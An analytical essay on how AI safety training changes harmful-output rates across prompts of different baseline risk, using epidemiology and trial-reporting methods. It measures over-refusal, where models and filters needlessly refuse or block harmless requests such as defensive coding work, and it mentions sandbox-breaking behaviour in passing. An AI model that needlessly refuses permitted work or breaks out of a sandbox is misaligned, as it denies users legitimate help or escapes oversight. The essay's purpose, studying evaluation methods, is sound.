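The link between toxic prompts and toxic output seems to be weaker in models trained to follow instructions. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.65 for base models, which lack this training, and 0.44 for models that have it. This would fit a larger absolute reduction in output toxicity on toxic prompts. But a correlation can also fall because the output became noisier, and the two groups contained different models.

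### The pattern on each scale

The table shows where the effect was larger in the comparisons that give enough numbers to calculate it on all three scales.

| Comparison | Absolute | Relative | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets for the two Llama models | Riskiest set | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| October 2025 update, all 13 categories | High risk | High risk | High risk |
| October 2025 update, 11 older categories | High risk, weakly | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
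| October 2025 update, jailbreaks | High risk | About equal | About equal |
| Further training of GPT-2 | Toxic prompts, slightly | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |

The evidence mostly suggests that safety training has a larger benefit, in absolute terms, where the reference model fails more often. This is the least surprising result, since training that cut failures by the same proportion everywhere would produce it. The pattern doesn't reliably predict the benefit in a single category. For example, the gains in threatening harassment and threatening hate were small.

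Only the full set of 13 categories suggests a larger relative benefit at high risk, and that result depends on two new tests in areas OpenAI was trying to improve. The GPT-2 result suggests a smaller relative benefit at high risk, but this may come from counting prompts with at least one failure. The results don't establish that relative reductions are constant, either. Among the 11 older categories, the change in failures ranged from a 12% increase to a 58% reduction, with no clear relation to the August failure rate. The topics a developer works on may matter more than how often the old model failed on them.

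Failures were fairly uncommon in most of these cases, so the odds scale adds little. It would matter most for prompts on which the model usually fails, such as the 120 Gupta and colleagues found with a baseline risk of at least 80%, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison for such prompts.

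## Where does most of the avoided harm lie, and what do needless refusals cost?

The published results suggest that safety training usually lowers risk by more percentage points on prompts where the reference model fails more often. But those prompts may be so rare in ordinary use that they account for only a small part of the total harm avoided.

### Many people at small risk

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 or over had about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30 but accounted for only 1% of births and 13% of cases. Mothers under 30 accounted for 51% of cases.

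Heart attacks followed a similar pattern in a British study that Rose describes. Among men who had both risk factors and early signs of heart disease, 22% had a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% of all the men. But this group was so small that it had only 12% of the heart attacks. Even a perfect treatment given only to these men would not have prevented the other 88%.

Rose called the result the prevention paradox, in which a measure can do a lot of good for a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Seat belts save many lives, although most people who wear one on a given day would have been fine without it. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, found the same pattern over 29 years of follow-up. Most dementia cases came from people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed dementia.

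The paradox doesn't apply to every disease. As *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* explains, concentrating on high-risk people can be more efficient when they account for many of the cases. Whether the paradox applies depends on how risk is distributed, for prompts as well as diseases.

### One million messages

Suppose a model receives a million messages, and a mitigation has these effects:

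| Messages | Number | Baseline risk | Risk with mitigation | Harmful outputs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Low risk | 999,900 | 0.02% | 0.01% | About 100 |

Low-risk messages account for 71% of the avoided harmful outputs, even though the benefit per message is 4,000 times larger for high-risk messages. The absolute reduction is 40 percentage points for a high-risk message and 0.01 points for a low-risk one. The relative reduction is also larger for high-risk messages (80% against 50%).

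This result depends on the number of high-risk messages. If there were more than about 250 in the million, they would account for most of the avoided harm. The example's 100 is realistic for some kinds of risk, since OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages.

A typical safety evaluation would hide the contribution of the low-risk group. If a developer tested 500 prompts of each kind, the mitigation would avoid 200 harmful outputs in the high-risk half and an average of 0.05 in the low-risk half. A random sample of real messages would contain both groups in the right proportions, but the developer would need about 235,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the low-risk group's rate of harmful outputs from 0.02% to 0.01%. Even then, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce several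 times as many false alarms as there were harmful outputs.

#### Are the low-risk messages really low-risk?

An average risk of 0.02% could mean that every message in the group has a tiny risk, or that 400 messages have a 50% risk and the rest have none. Both produce the same 200 harmful outputs. In the second case, most of the avoided harm would come from high-risk messages that the developer's risk score failed to identify.

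A developer can tell whether the risk is spread evenly across messages or concentrated in 400 of them by collecting ten new answers from the reference model to each message that got a harmful answer. Hardly any of the new answers will be harmful if the risk is spread evenly, but about half will be if it is concentrated. A developer can study 400 bad prompts and train against them, but can reduce a tiny risk on every message only by making the model more reliable in general.

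#### When some failures are worse than others

So far, every harmful output has counted equally. If a failure on a high-risk message is ten times as bad as one on a low-risk message, the 40 failures avoided in the high-risk group count as 400, and that group accounts for 80% of the avoided harm instead of 29%. The high-risk group accounts for most of the avoided harm once a high-risk failure is more than 2.5 times as bad as a low-risk one.

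Failures on low-risk prompts could also be the more severe ones, because models may refuse the most dangerous requests most reliably. If each low-risk failure were ten times worse than a high-risk one, low-risk failures would account for 96% of the avoided harm. A developer therefore can't tell which group matters more from failure rates and traffic alone.

### Refusals as a side effect

Over-refusal is the closest equivalent to a drug's side effects. If the mitigation in the example adds 0.1 percentage points of needless refusals on low-risk messages, the model refuses about 1,000 more harmless requests to avoid about 100 harmful outputs in that group.

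Rose warned about the same problem in medicine, where a small risk can easily outweigh the benefit of a treatment that helps each person only a little. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Harms this rare are hard to detect. A developer who tests 1,000 harmless prompts and sees no refusals still can't rule out a refusal rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 refusals per million harmless messages.

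#### The break-even risk

To compare benefits with costs, a developer has to put them in the same units. Let s be the severity of a harmful output, with an ordinary one counted as 1, and let w be the badness of one needless refusal on the same scale. If the mitigation raises the chance of a needless refusal by c, then for each message

net benefit = s(p₀ − p₁) − wc

If the mitigation removes a fraction r of the baseline risk, p₀ − p₁ is rp₀, and the net benefit is zero when

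p₀ = wc / (sr)

The mitigation does more harm than good on messages below this baseline risk. Hayward and colleagues used a formula of the same form for simulated patients, and some real trials also found that low-risk patients got side effects without any benefit.

For the low-risk messages, r is 0.5, c is 0.001 and s is 1. The break-even risk then depends entirely on w:

| Needless refusals as bad as one harmful output | w | Break-even baseline risk |
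|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0002% |

The low-risk messages have a baseline risk of 0.02%, so safety training prevents as much harm on them as its needless refusals cause if one harmful output is as bad as ten needless refusals.

A mitigation can be worthwhile overall and still make things worse for most messages. Suppose one harmful output is as bad as eight needless refusals, and none of the 100 high-risk messages is a harmless request. The low-risk group gains 100 from avoided harm and loses 125 from refusals, for a net loss of 25. The high-risk group gains 40 and loses nothing, so the total is a gain of 15. Using the mitigation only on the high-risk group would raise the total gain to 40.

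Only a filter could be that selective, and it would first have to identify the 100 high-risk messages. Even if it caught them all and wrongly blocked only 0.1% of the others, it would block ten low-risk messages for every high-risk one, resulting in the same 1,000 needless refusals.

#### Why the weight is a value judgement

Developers can estimate baseline risk, the size of the reduction and the number of extra refusals by experiment, but they have to judge for themselves how many refused questions are as bad as one harmful answer. That means weighing harm to the user who was refused against harm to someone who may never have used the model.

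Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes a similar conflict in health policy between protecting the vulnerable and doing as much good as possible. Two people who agree on every number in the million-message example could still disagree about whether to use the mitigation because one cares more about the few users in serious danger.

The choice of weight still depends partly on facts about what the user loses. A user who can reword a question about cleaning products loses a few seconds, but a nurse who urgently needs to know a dangerous dose may lose much more. The loss also depends on what the user gets instead of an answer from the model they asked. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology,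 an older Claude model answers it. This is usually a smaller loss than getting no answer.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, uses this to defend the filters on an earlier version. He argues that users should compare sometimes getting the weaker model's answer with having only the weaker model, since Anthropic was never going to release the strong one unfiltered. He still wants far fewer false alarms, but understands why Anthropic prioritizes catching dangerous requests.

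A developer who releases a mitigation implicitly chooses a range for the weight. The mitigation in the example causes 1,000 needless refusals and avoids 140 harmful outputs, so releasing it makes sense only if a harmful output is at least as bad as about seven needless refusals. Anthropic openly made this kind of choice when it gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a "wider safety margin" than those of Claude Opus 5, accepting more false alarms because the model was more capable.

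### Over-refusal in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic measures over-refusal with harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering the same policy areas and languages as its harmful requests. These are the rates in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1:

| Model | Without standing instructions | With claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
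| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic also gave rates of 0.35% and 0.55% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The claude.ai instructions reduced Fable 5.1's harmful-output rate by 4.86 percentage points and increased over-refusal by 0.34 points. These figures come from separate sets of prompts, so the number of harmful answers avoided per needless refusal depends on how common each kind of request is. If harmful requests and sensitive but harmless ones were equally common, the instructions would prevent about 14 harmful answers for every needless refusal. If users sent 100 of the harmless kind for every harmful one, they would cause seven needless refusals for every harmful answer avoided.

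The card's results for three sensitive topics illustrate how the balance can change with baseline risk. These are the effects of the instructions on Fable 5.1's answers to single messages:

| Topic | Harmful answers without instructions | Harmful answers with instructions | Absolute reduction | Added over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating | 4.31% | 0.57% | 3.74 points | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.70% | 0% | 0.70 points | 0.45 points |
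| Child safety | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.08 points | 0.17 points |

As the baseline risk falls, safety training prevents fewer failures, but it does not cause fewer needless refusals. For child safety, training adds more needless refusals than it prevents failures, even if harmful and harmless requests are equally common, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Most people would probably accept many needless refusals to prevent one serious child safety failure.

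Results from single messages also understate the instructions' effect. The instructions raised the share of simulated long conversations with appropriate behaviour throughout from 84% to 100% for child safety, and from 60% to 94% for suicide and self-harm. A developer who calculated the break-even risk from single messages alone would underestimate the benefit.

#### Why these rates don't transfer to ordinary use

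Most ordinary messages are about things like recipes, homework and code, and give a model no reason to refuse. If 1% of messages resembled Anthropic's sensitive test prompts and the model never needlessly refused the rest, a needless refusal rate of 0.34% on those prompts would mean 34 needless refusals per million messages. A mitigation would have to be much more disruptive to cause the 1,000 needless refusals in the earlier example.

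The rate of needless refusals also depends on what users ask about. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that the model needlessly refused 0.23% of test prompts, and that most of these refusals involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A security company could therefore see a far higher rate than a cookery site. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests on cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

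Other features of the test make its rates too low. It counts only answers in which the model declined to engage, so an answer full of needless warnings passes. Anthropic also ran it without the filters it uses in its products. Mowshowitz estimated that Fable 5's filters switched to a weaker model on something like 5% of ordinary requests. Some of those switches were justified, but the figure is about eight times Fable 5's over-refusal rate on claude.ai, even though the test prompts were all on sensitive subjects.

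Including the filters can change which model looks most restrictive. Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate in the table. But when Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity-related traffic and picked out the purely defensive coding work, Fable 5.1's filters blocked more of it than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) also found that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on a coding benchmark than Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, because its cybersecurity filters reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A test that counts only the model's own refusals would miss both effects.

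*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. Pogorelec reports about 55% fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic is right, the filters mostly became more accurate, and users benefited without an increase in harm.

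The size of that gain depends on how often the old filters blocked requests. A 55% reduction would spare 11,000 requests per million if they blocked 2% of requests, but only 1,100 if they blocked 0.2%. To compare either number with the harm avoided, one would also need to know how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

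## How should an evaluation report show the effect by risk?

Developers already divide their safety results in several ways. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports separate results for harmful and harmless requests, for single messages and long conversations, and for the model with and without the claude.ai instructions. It also has separate tables for child safety and self-harm. An earlier Anthropic card includes a section of "experimental, higher-difficulty evaluations", presumably because the standard set had become too easy. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that Opus 4.5 already scored 99.78% on the standard harmful requests. OpenAI's cards give a rate for each category of harm and add separate tests for jailbreaks and images.

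None of this sorts prompts by baseline risk. A harder prompt set comes closest, but its average can hide differences between prompts, just as a standard set's average can.

### What current system cards leave out

Readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1's harmful-output rate of 5.33% without standing instructions comes from one prompt in 19 failing every time or from every prompt failing once in 19 attempts.

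Readers also can't compare two models' results on the same prompt. Opus 5 failed on 3.66% of the prompts, and Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33%. If each model always responded to a given prompt in the same way, Fable 5.1 may have failed on every prompt that Opus 5 failed on, plus another 1.67% of the prompts. Or it may have succeeded on all the prompts that Opus 5 failed on and failed on a different 5.33%.

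Categories are a poor substitute for risk levels. Anthropic grades long conversations by different rules in each category and warns against comparing scores between categories, so Fable 5.1's scores of 60% for self-harm and 84% for child safety don't show which subject has the higher baseline risk.

Anthropic's tables for harmful requests also omit the most informative reference model, a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic has this version, and sometimes gives outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training. Because the tables include only finished models, readers can't see what the safety training as a whole achieved.

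In *GPT 5.5: The System Card*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what one of its tests measures. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, so failures became about 18 times as common, but readers don't know what kind of prompt the models failed on. He also objects that OpenAI's mental health results record only whether an answer broke its policy, not whether it helped the user.

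### Adapting the proposal for clinical trials

In their 2010 proposal for trial reports, Kent and colleagues made five recommendations, all of which have a close equivalent for prompts:

| Clinical trial | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Show the distribution of predicted baseline risk, overall and in each treatment group | Show how many test prompts there are at each level of baseline risk, overall and in each category |
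| Report absolute and relative risk reductions by predicted risk | Do the same, using the same prompts for both models |
| Choose a few other subgroups in advance, each with a strong justification | Name the few topics, languages or types of jailbreak where the mitigation should work differently |
| Label all other subgroup results as exploratory | Put the remaining breakdowns in an appendix |
| Report every analysis, and test whether effects differ between groups | Do the same, and don't infer a difference because only one group's result is significant |

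**The spread of risk.** Trial reports usually list risk factors one at a time, which doesn't show how much patients differ in overall risk. Kent and colleagues ask for the average and median predicted risk, with quartiles or a histogram if the distribution is skewed. The distribution of risk across prompts can be extremely skewed. Among the 5,000 jailbreak prompts that Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 times each, the average risk was roughly 10%, but more than half the prompts never got a harmful answer.

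**Reductions at each level.** Kent and colleagues include a sample table for a treatment that lowers risk by 30% overall. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, 3.9% of the treated group had the bad outcome, compared with 3.5% of the control group. This difference doesn't show that the treatment harms low-risk patients, because only 17 treated and 15 control patients had the bad outcome, and the confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from −122% to 43%. Safety evaluations should also report these counts and intervals, because their low-risk groups will often have just as few failures.

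**Other subgroups.** Mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance would have been reasonable subgroups to choose in advance for OpenAI's October 2025 update, because the update trained the model in those areas. Most breakdowns have no such justification. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations, so even if the mitigation worked equally well in all of them, about six would still appear to differ from the rest by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold.

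*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this rule to safety and other benchmarks. It corrects its main tests for multiple comparisons and labels its analyses of individual benchmarks as exploratory.

A mitigation can have a statistically significant effect in one risk group and not in another only because the second group had fewer failures. Kent and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the effects differ. They advise using each patient's exact risk in this test, because that gives more power than comparing groups. They would still use the groups for the table.

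If a large enough trial finds no such difference, they suggest assuming that the relative reduction is the same for everyone. That assumption is less safe for prompts, because a constant risk ratio and a constant odds ratio give such different predictions at high baseline risk.

### A model table

Suppose a developer tests a mitigation on 1,000 unrelated prompts about sensitive subjects. The developer sorts the prompts by baseline risk using one set of answers from the reference model, then collects new answers from both models. Using separate answers for the sorting prevents chance variation in them from creating a false pattern. All the numbers are invented, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

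| Baseline risk | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Harmful before | Harmful after | Absolute reduction, in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 400 | 200 | 0.20% | 0.07% | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) | 65% (52% to 75%) |
| 1% to 10% | 300 | 50 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 2.6 (2.2 to 3.0) | 65% (58% to 71%) |
| 10% to 50% | 200 | 20 | 25.0% | 10.5% | 14.5 (12.4 to 16.6) | 58% (51% to 64%) |
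| Over 50% | 100 | 20 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 (5.2 to 14.8) | 14% (7% to 21%) |
| **All prompts** | **1,000** | | **13.3%** | **8.5%** | **4.7 (4.0 to 5.5)** | **36% (30% to 41%)** |

Most current system cards would report only the last row. The other rows show that the mitigation cut the risk by more than half for most prompts but only slightly for the riskiest ones.

Another table can show what this means in use:

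| Baseline risk | Serious share of harmful answers, before and after | Added over-refusal | Traffic weight | Share of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 10%, 10% | 0.2 points | 90% | 20% |
| 1% to 10% | 15%, 10% | 0.8 points | 8% | 35% |
| 10% to 50% | 20%, 12% | 2.0 points | 1.5% | 37% |
| Over 50% | 30%, 30% | Too few harmless prompts | 0.5% | 8% |

The traffic weight is each group's share of real messages on these subjects. Multiplying it by the absolute reduction gives the number of harmful outputs avoided, which is used to calculate the last column. The mitigation cuts harmful outputs from 1,225 to about 630 per 100,000 messages, a 48% reduction. The reduction is 36% on the test set, which contains far more high-risk prompts than real traffic.

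The group above 50% accounts for only one message in 200 but 47% of the remaining harmful outputs and 71% of the serious ones. These are the most informative figures in the two tables for a developer deciding what to work on next.

To measure over-refusal, the developer needs harmless requests sorted by the same measure of risk. The added refusals matter most in the lowest-risk group, where an increase of 0.2 points could mean up to 180 needless refusals to avoid 117 harmful outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the relative weight given to a needless refusal and a harmful output, as in the break-even calculation for net benefit.

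The traffic weights are the least certain part of the second table, because a developer has to estimate the risk of real messages without sampling each one many times. If the top group were 1% of traffic instead of 0.5%, its share of the harm avoided would roughly double. A report should give a range for the weights or show how the last column changes with them.

### A plot of risk after against risk before

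A plot makes the pattern easier to see. The horizontal axis is the risk under the reference model, the vertical axis is the risk with the mitigation, and each risk group is a point with error bars. Three lines help readers interpret the points:

- **No effect** is the diagonal, where the risk is the same before and after.
- **A constant risk ratio** is a straight line from the origin, below the diagonal.
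- **A constant odds ratio** is a curve that sags below the diagonal and meets it again at 100%.

With both constants set to 0.35, the invented results compare with the lines as follows:

| Risk before | Observed risk after | Constant risk ratio | Constant odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 25.0% | 10.5% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| 70.0% | 60.0% | 24.5% | 45.0% |

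The first three points fit the constant odds ratio curve well, but the last is far above both lines. Part of that gap comes from averaging prompts with different risks, which always pushes a group's point above the constant odds ratio curve. If the risks in the top group typically differ from their average by 13 points, the expected figure is about 47% instead of 45%. The other 13 points of the gap remain unexplained, so the mitigation seems weaker on these prompts even on the odds scale.

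Faint dots for individual prompts can help explain the effect, because they would show whether the mitigation fixed 14 of the 100 worst prompts and left the rest unchanged, or improved all 100 slightly.

Ordinary axes would squeeze the two lowest groups into a corner. The developer can avoid this by using log-odds axes, which space 0.1%, 1% and 10% roughly evenly. A constant odds ratio then appears as a straight line parallel to the diagonal, so readers can see whether the odds ratio changes with risk.

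### Calculating the intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out many of the basic methods for putting confidence intervals on language model evaluations. He recommends calculating the difference between two models separately for each question, then averaging the differences. This removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others for both models. The standard error of the difference is

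√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the smaller the result.

In the invented example, pairing narrows the interval for the overall absolute reduction from 2.9–6.6 points to 4.0–5.5 points. Pairing helps less within a risk group, because the prompts there have similar risks. In the group with baseline risks from 10% to 50%, it reduces the standard error only from 1.3 points to 1.1 points.

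The standard error also needs correcting when prompts are related. One of Miller's examples is a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. The standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 were treated as independent, and 1.62 when the calculation allowed for the 250 groups. A safety test with translated prompts would have the same problem. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

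Miller also shows when collecting more answers to each question is worthwhile. In one example, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. But extra answers stop helping once the remaining noise is small compared with the real differences between questions. In the top group of the model table, collecting ten times as many answers per prompt would shrink the margin only from about 4.8 points to 4.0, so the developer should add prompts instead. More answers would still help a lot in the lowest group.

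He warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. This would be especially harmful for an analysis by baseline risk, because at a temperature of zero the model either always fails or never fails on most prompts, which would leave the middle risk groups almost empty.

#### These prompts or prompts like them

The right interval also depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its accuracy on all the similar questions that the set could have included. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

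For the 100 worst prompts in the example, the absolute reduction of 10 points is accurate to within about three points. For other prompts of the same kind, the margin is about five points, because the mitigation might have had a different effect on another 100. The model table uses the wider intervals, which are right for predicting how the mitigation will work in use. Even these hold only if the test prompts resemble the prompts users will send.

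Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, which are regressions that give each question its own term for difficulty. These regressions separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of AI models scored about 83%. On the first task, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others, while on the second they were less consistent and the questions differed less. In a safety evaluation, separating these two kinds of variation would help show whether a failure rate comes from a few high-risk prompts or from small risks on many.

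The summary also reports that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 models. This is another reason to measure the risk of prompts instead of relying on people's impressions.

#### A model with an interaction

A mixed model can test whether the effect of a mitigation changes with baseline risk. For each answer,

log odds of harm = α + βT + γL + δLT + u + vT

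This adds two terms for each prompt, u and v, to the risk-modelling regression for clinical trials. T is now 1 for the mitigated model and 0 for the reference model. L is the prompt's baseline risk, measured separately and converted to log odds, with zero set at a convenient risk such as 10%. The other terms are:

- **α** is the log odds of a harmful answer from the reference model when L is zero.
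- **β** is the effect of the mitigation when L is zero. If β is −1.05, the odds ratio there is e^(−1.05), or 0.35.
- **γ** shows how closely the reference model's new answers follow the risk measure. It should be about 1 if the measure is accurate.
- **δ** is the interaction. It shows how much the log of the odds ratio changes for each unit of L.
- **u** is the difference between a prompt's own baseline risk and what L predicts.
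- **v** is the difference between the mitigation's effect on that prompt and its typical effect at that level of risk.

If δ is positive, the mitigation gets weaker on the odds scale as risk rises. With β at −1.05 and both u and v at zero, these are the predicted risks after the mitigation:

| Baseline risk | δ = 0 | δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 26% | 33% |
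| 90% | 76% | 86% |

A negative δ doesn't necessarily mean that a mitigation works especially well on difficult prompts, because a constant risk ratio would also produce a negative δ. Few readers can interpret δ directly, so the report should convert the model's predictions into percentages for each risk group.

The formula also assumes that the log odds ratio changes in a straight line. In the model table, it is almost flat for three groups and then jumps. A single δ would turn that jump into a gradual change, which is a good reason to publish the plot alongside the regression and to try a flexible curve if there are enough data.

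*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* uses a simpler model of this kind, with a separate baseline for each prompt, to test for an interaction between two conditions, one of which is the use of search. A developer could therefore apply the method with existing statistical software, but would need several answers to each prompt from both models to estimate v as well.

Having a language model grade many answers in sequence can cause a different problem, because each score may depend partly on what the model saw earlier. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that a statistical model with this dependence predicted the scores from three commercial models well. Shuffling the answers and averaging the scores can still identify the best system, but can mislead about the size of differences between groups, including risk groups. Grading each answer in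 a fresh conversation would therefore be safer.

#### When there are few answers

Some tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical Bayesian model from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The model applies a form of shrinkage to all the groups at once, so the estimate for a risk group with only three failures also uses data from neighbouring groups.

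One of their examples is close to an analysis by baseline risk. They ran four models on 165 tasks at three difficulty levels, with about ten attempts per task, and tested whether more reasoning helped two of the models. It clearly helped o3-mini at every level, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a standard binomial model. It gives each observation its own probability of success and allows many of these probabilities to be close to zero or one. A beta-binomial model may also be needed for prompts that almost always or almost never get harmful answers.

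Borrowing information can also hide the pattern the developer is looking for. If a mitigation fails only in a small high-risk group, the method will pull that group's result towards the better results elsewhere. The size of this shift depends on the prior, which is the analyst's assumption, made before seeing the data, about how much the effect is likely to differ between groups. A report should state the prior and show whether the conclusion changes under one that allows larger differences.

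I would also avoid Luettgau and colleagues' rule of treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A group with very few failures has a wide interval, which may contain a narrower one simply because there isn't enough data to tell the models apart. An interval for the difference between the models is much easier to interpret.

### What to fix in advance

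The developer should write down at least four choices before comparing the models.

If the **reference model** is a helpful-only model, the results show the effect of all the safety training, but most of the plainly harmful requests may end up in the top risk group. If it is last year's model, many of those requests will be in the bottom group, and the results will also reflect every other difference between the two models. Both comparisons are useful. Anthropic notes that its rates for older models change between system cards because it updates its tests, so the developer needs to run the reference model on the current test instead of copying an old result.

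**The risk measure.** The plan should specify whether baseline risk comes from separate answers or an outside score, along with the model settings and the grader. Running the whole analysis on two sets of answers from the reference model is an easy check for false patterns.

Fixed cut-points for baseline risk, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, mean the same thing in every report, while cut-points that divide the prompts into quarters depend on which prompts the developer included.

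The tables should give both absolute and relative reductions, but the plan should name the scale for the main test. Otherwise the developer could look at the results on each scale and emphasise the one on which the mitigation looks best.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is the number of answers required. The example takes 101,000 from each model, in addition to those used for sorting, but 80,000 of them are for the lowest risk group. A developer who mainly wants to know about prompts with a baseline risk above 1% could measure the other three groups with 21,000. An outside score would reduce the number of answers needed for sorting, especially at the low end. With 50 sorting answers per prompt, a prompt with a risk of 0.5% has a 22% chance of producing at least one harmful answer and looking riskier than it is.

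For the lowest group, the developer can't save money by sampling fewer answers without losing precision. With 20 answers per prompt instead of 200, it would expect about 16 harmful answers before the mitigation and six after, and the interval for the relative reduction would run from about 8% to 87%. The developer could combine the two lowest groups or report only an upper limit on the remaining risk. Either would be better than leaving the row out, since the lowest group can account for a large share of the harm avoided.

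Publishing the results might also help attackers. They would learn from the model table that some prompts still work more than half the time, which would encourage them to keep looking. But the table doesn't include the prompts or their topics, and people who try to break models for a living would probably find such prompts anyway. A table that combined risk level with narrow topics, such as particular kinds of weapon, would be much more useful to attackers. Developers could publish the totals and give the breakdown by topic only to regulators and trusted evaluators.

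A dishonest developer could also choose flattering cut-points. Combining the top two groups in the model table gives a single group above 10%, whose failure rate falls from 40% to 27%. That is a relative reduction of about a third, which hides the reduction of only 14% on the worst prompts. Fixing the cut-points in advance and publishing the plot with a dot for each prompt both make this harder. If the developer also releases each prompt's results without its text, readers can try other cut-points themselves.

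Developers may still have little reason to publish a table that makes a successful mitigation look worse. Kent and colleagues likewise expected drug companies to resist risk-based analyses, because a company with a positive trial wants approval for as many patients as possible. They thought these analyses would remain rare unless journals, funders and regulators insisted on them. System cards don't have to pass journal review, so the pressure would have to come mainly from regulators and large customers.

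### When a single average is enough

An evaluation can report only the average effect if the prompts are a random sample of real use, the failures are about equally serious, and the only question is how many failures the mitigation prevents in total. The average is also enough when the prompts all have similar baseline risks, or for routine checks during training that only need to catch a sudden change.

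Reports on small tests should usually give only the average too. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1's score for long conversations about self-harm had a margin of 14 points in either direction, and splitting the conversations into risk groups would make the margins even wider. The developer could publish the average with its interval and collect more conversations before claiming where the mitigation works best.
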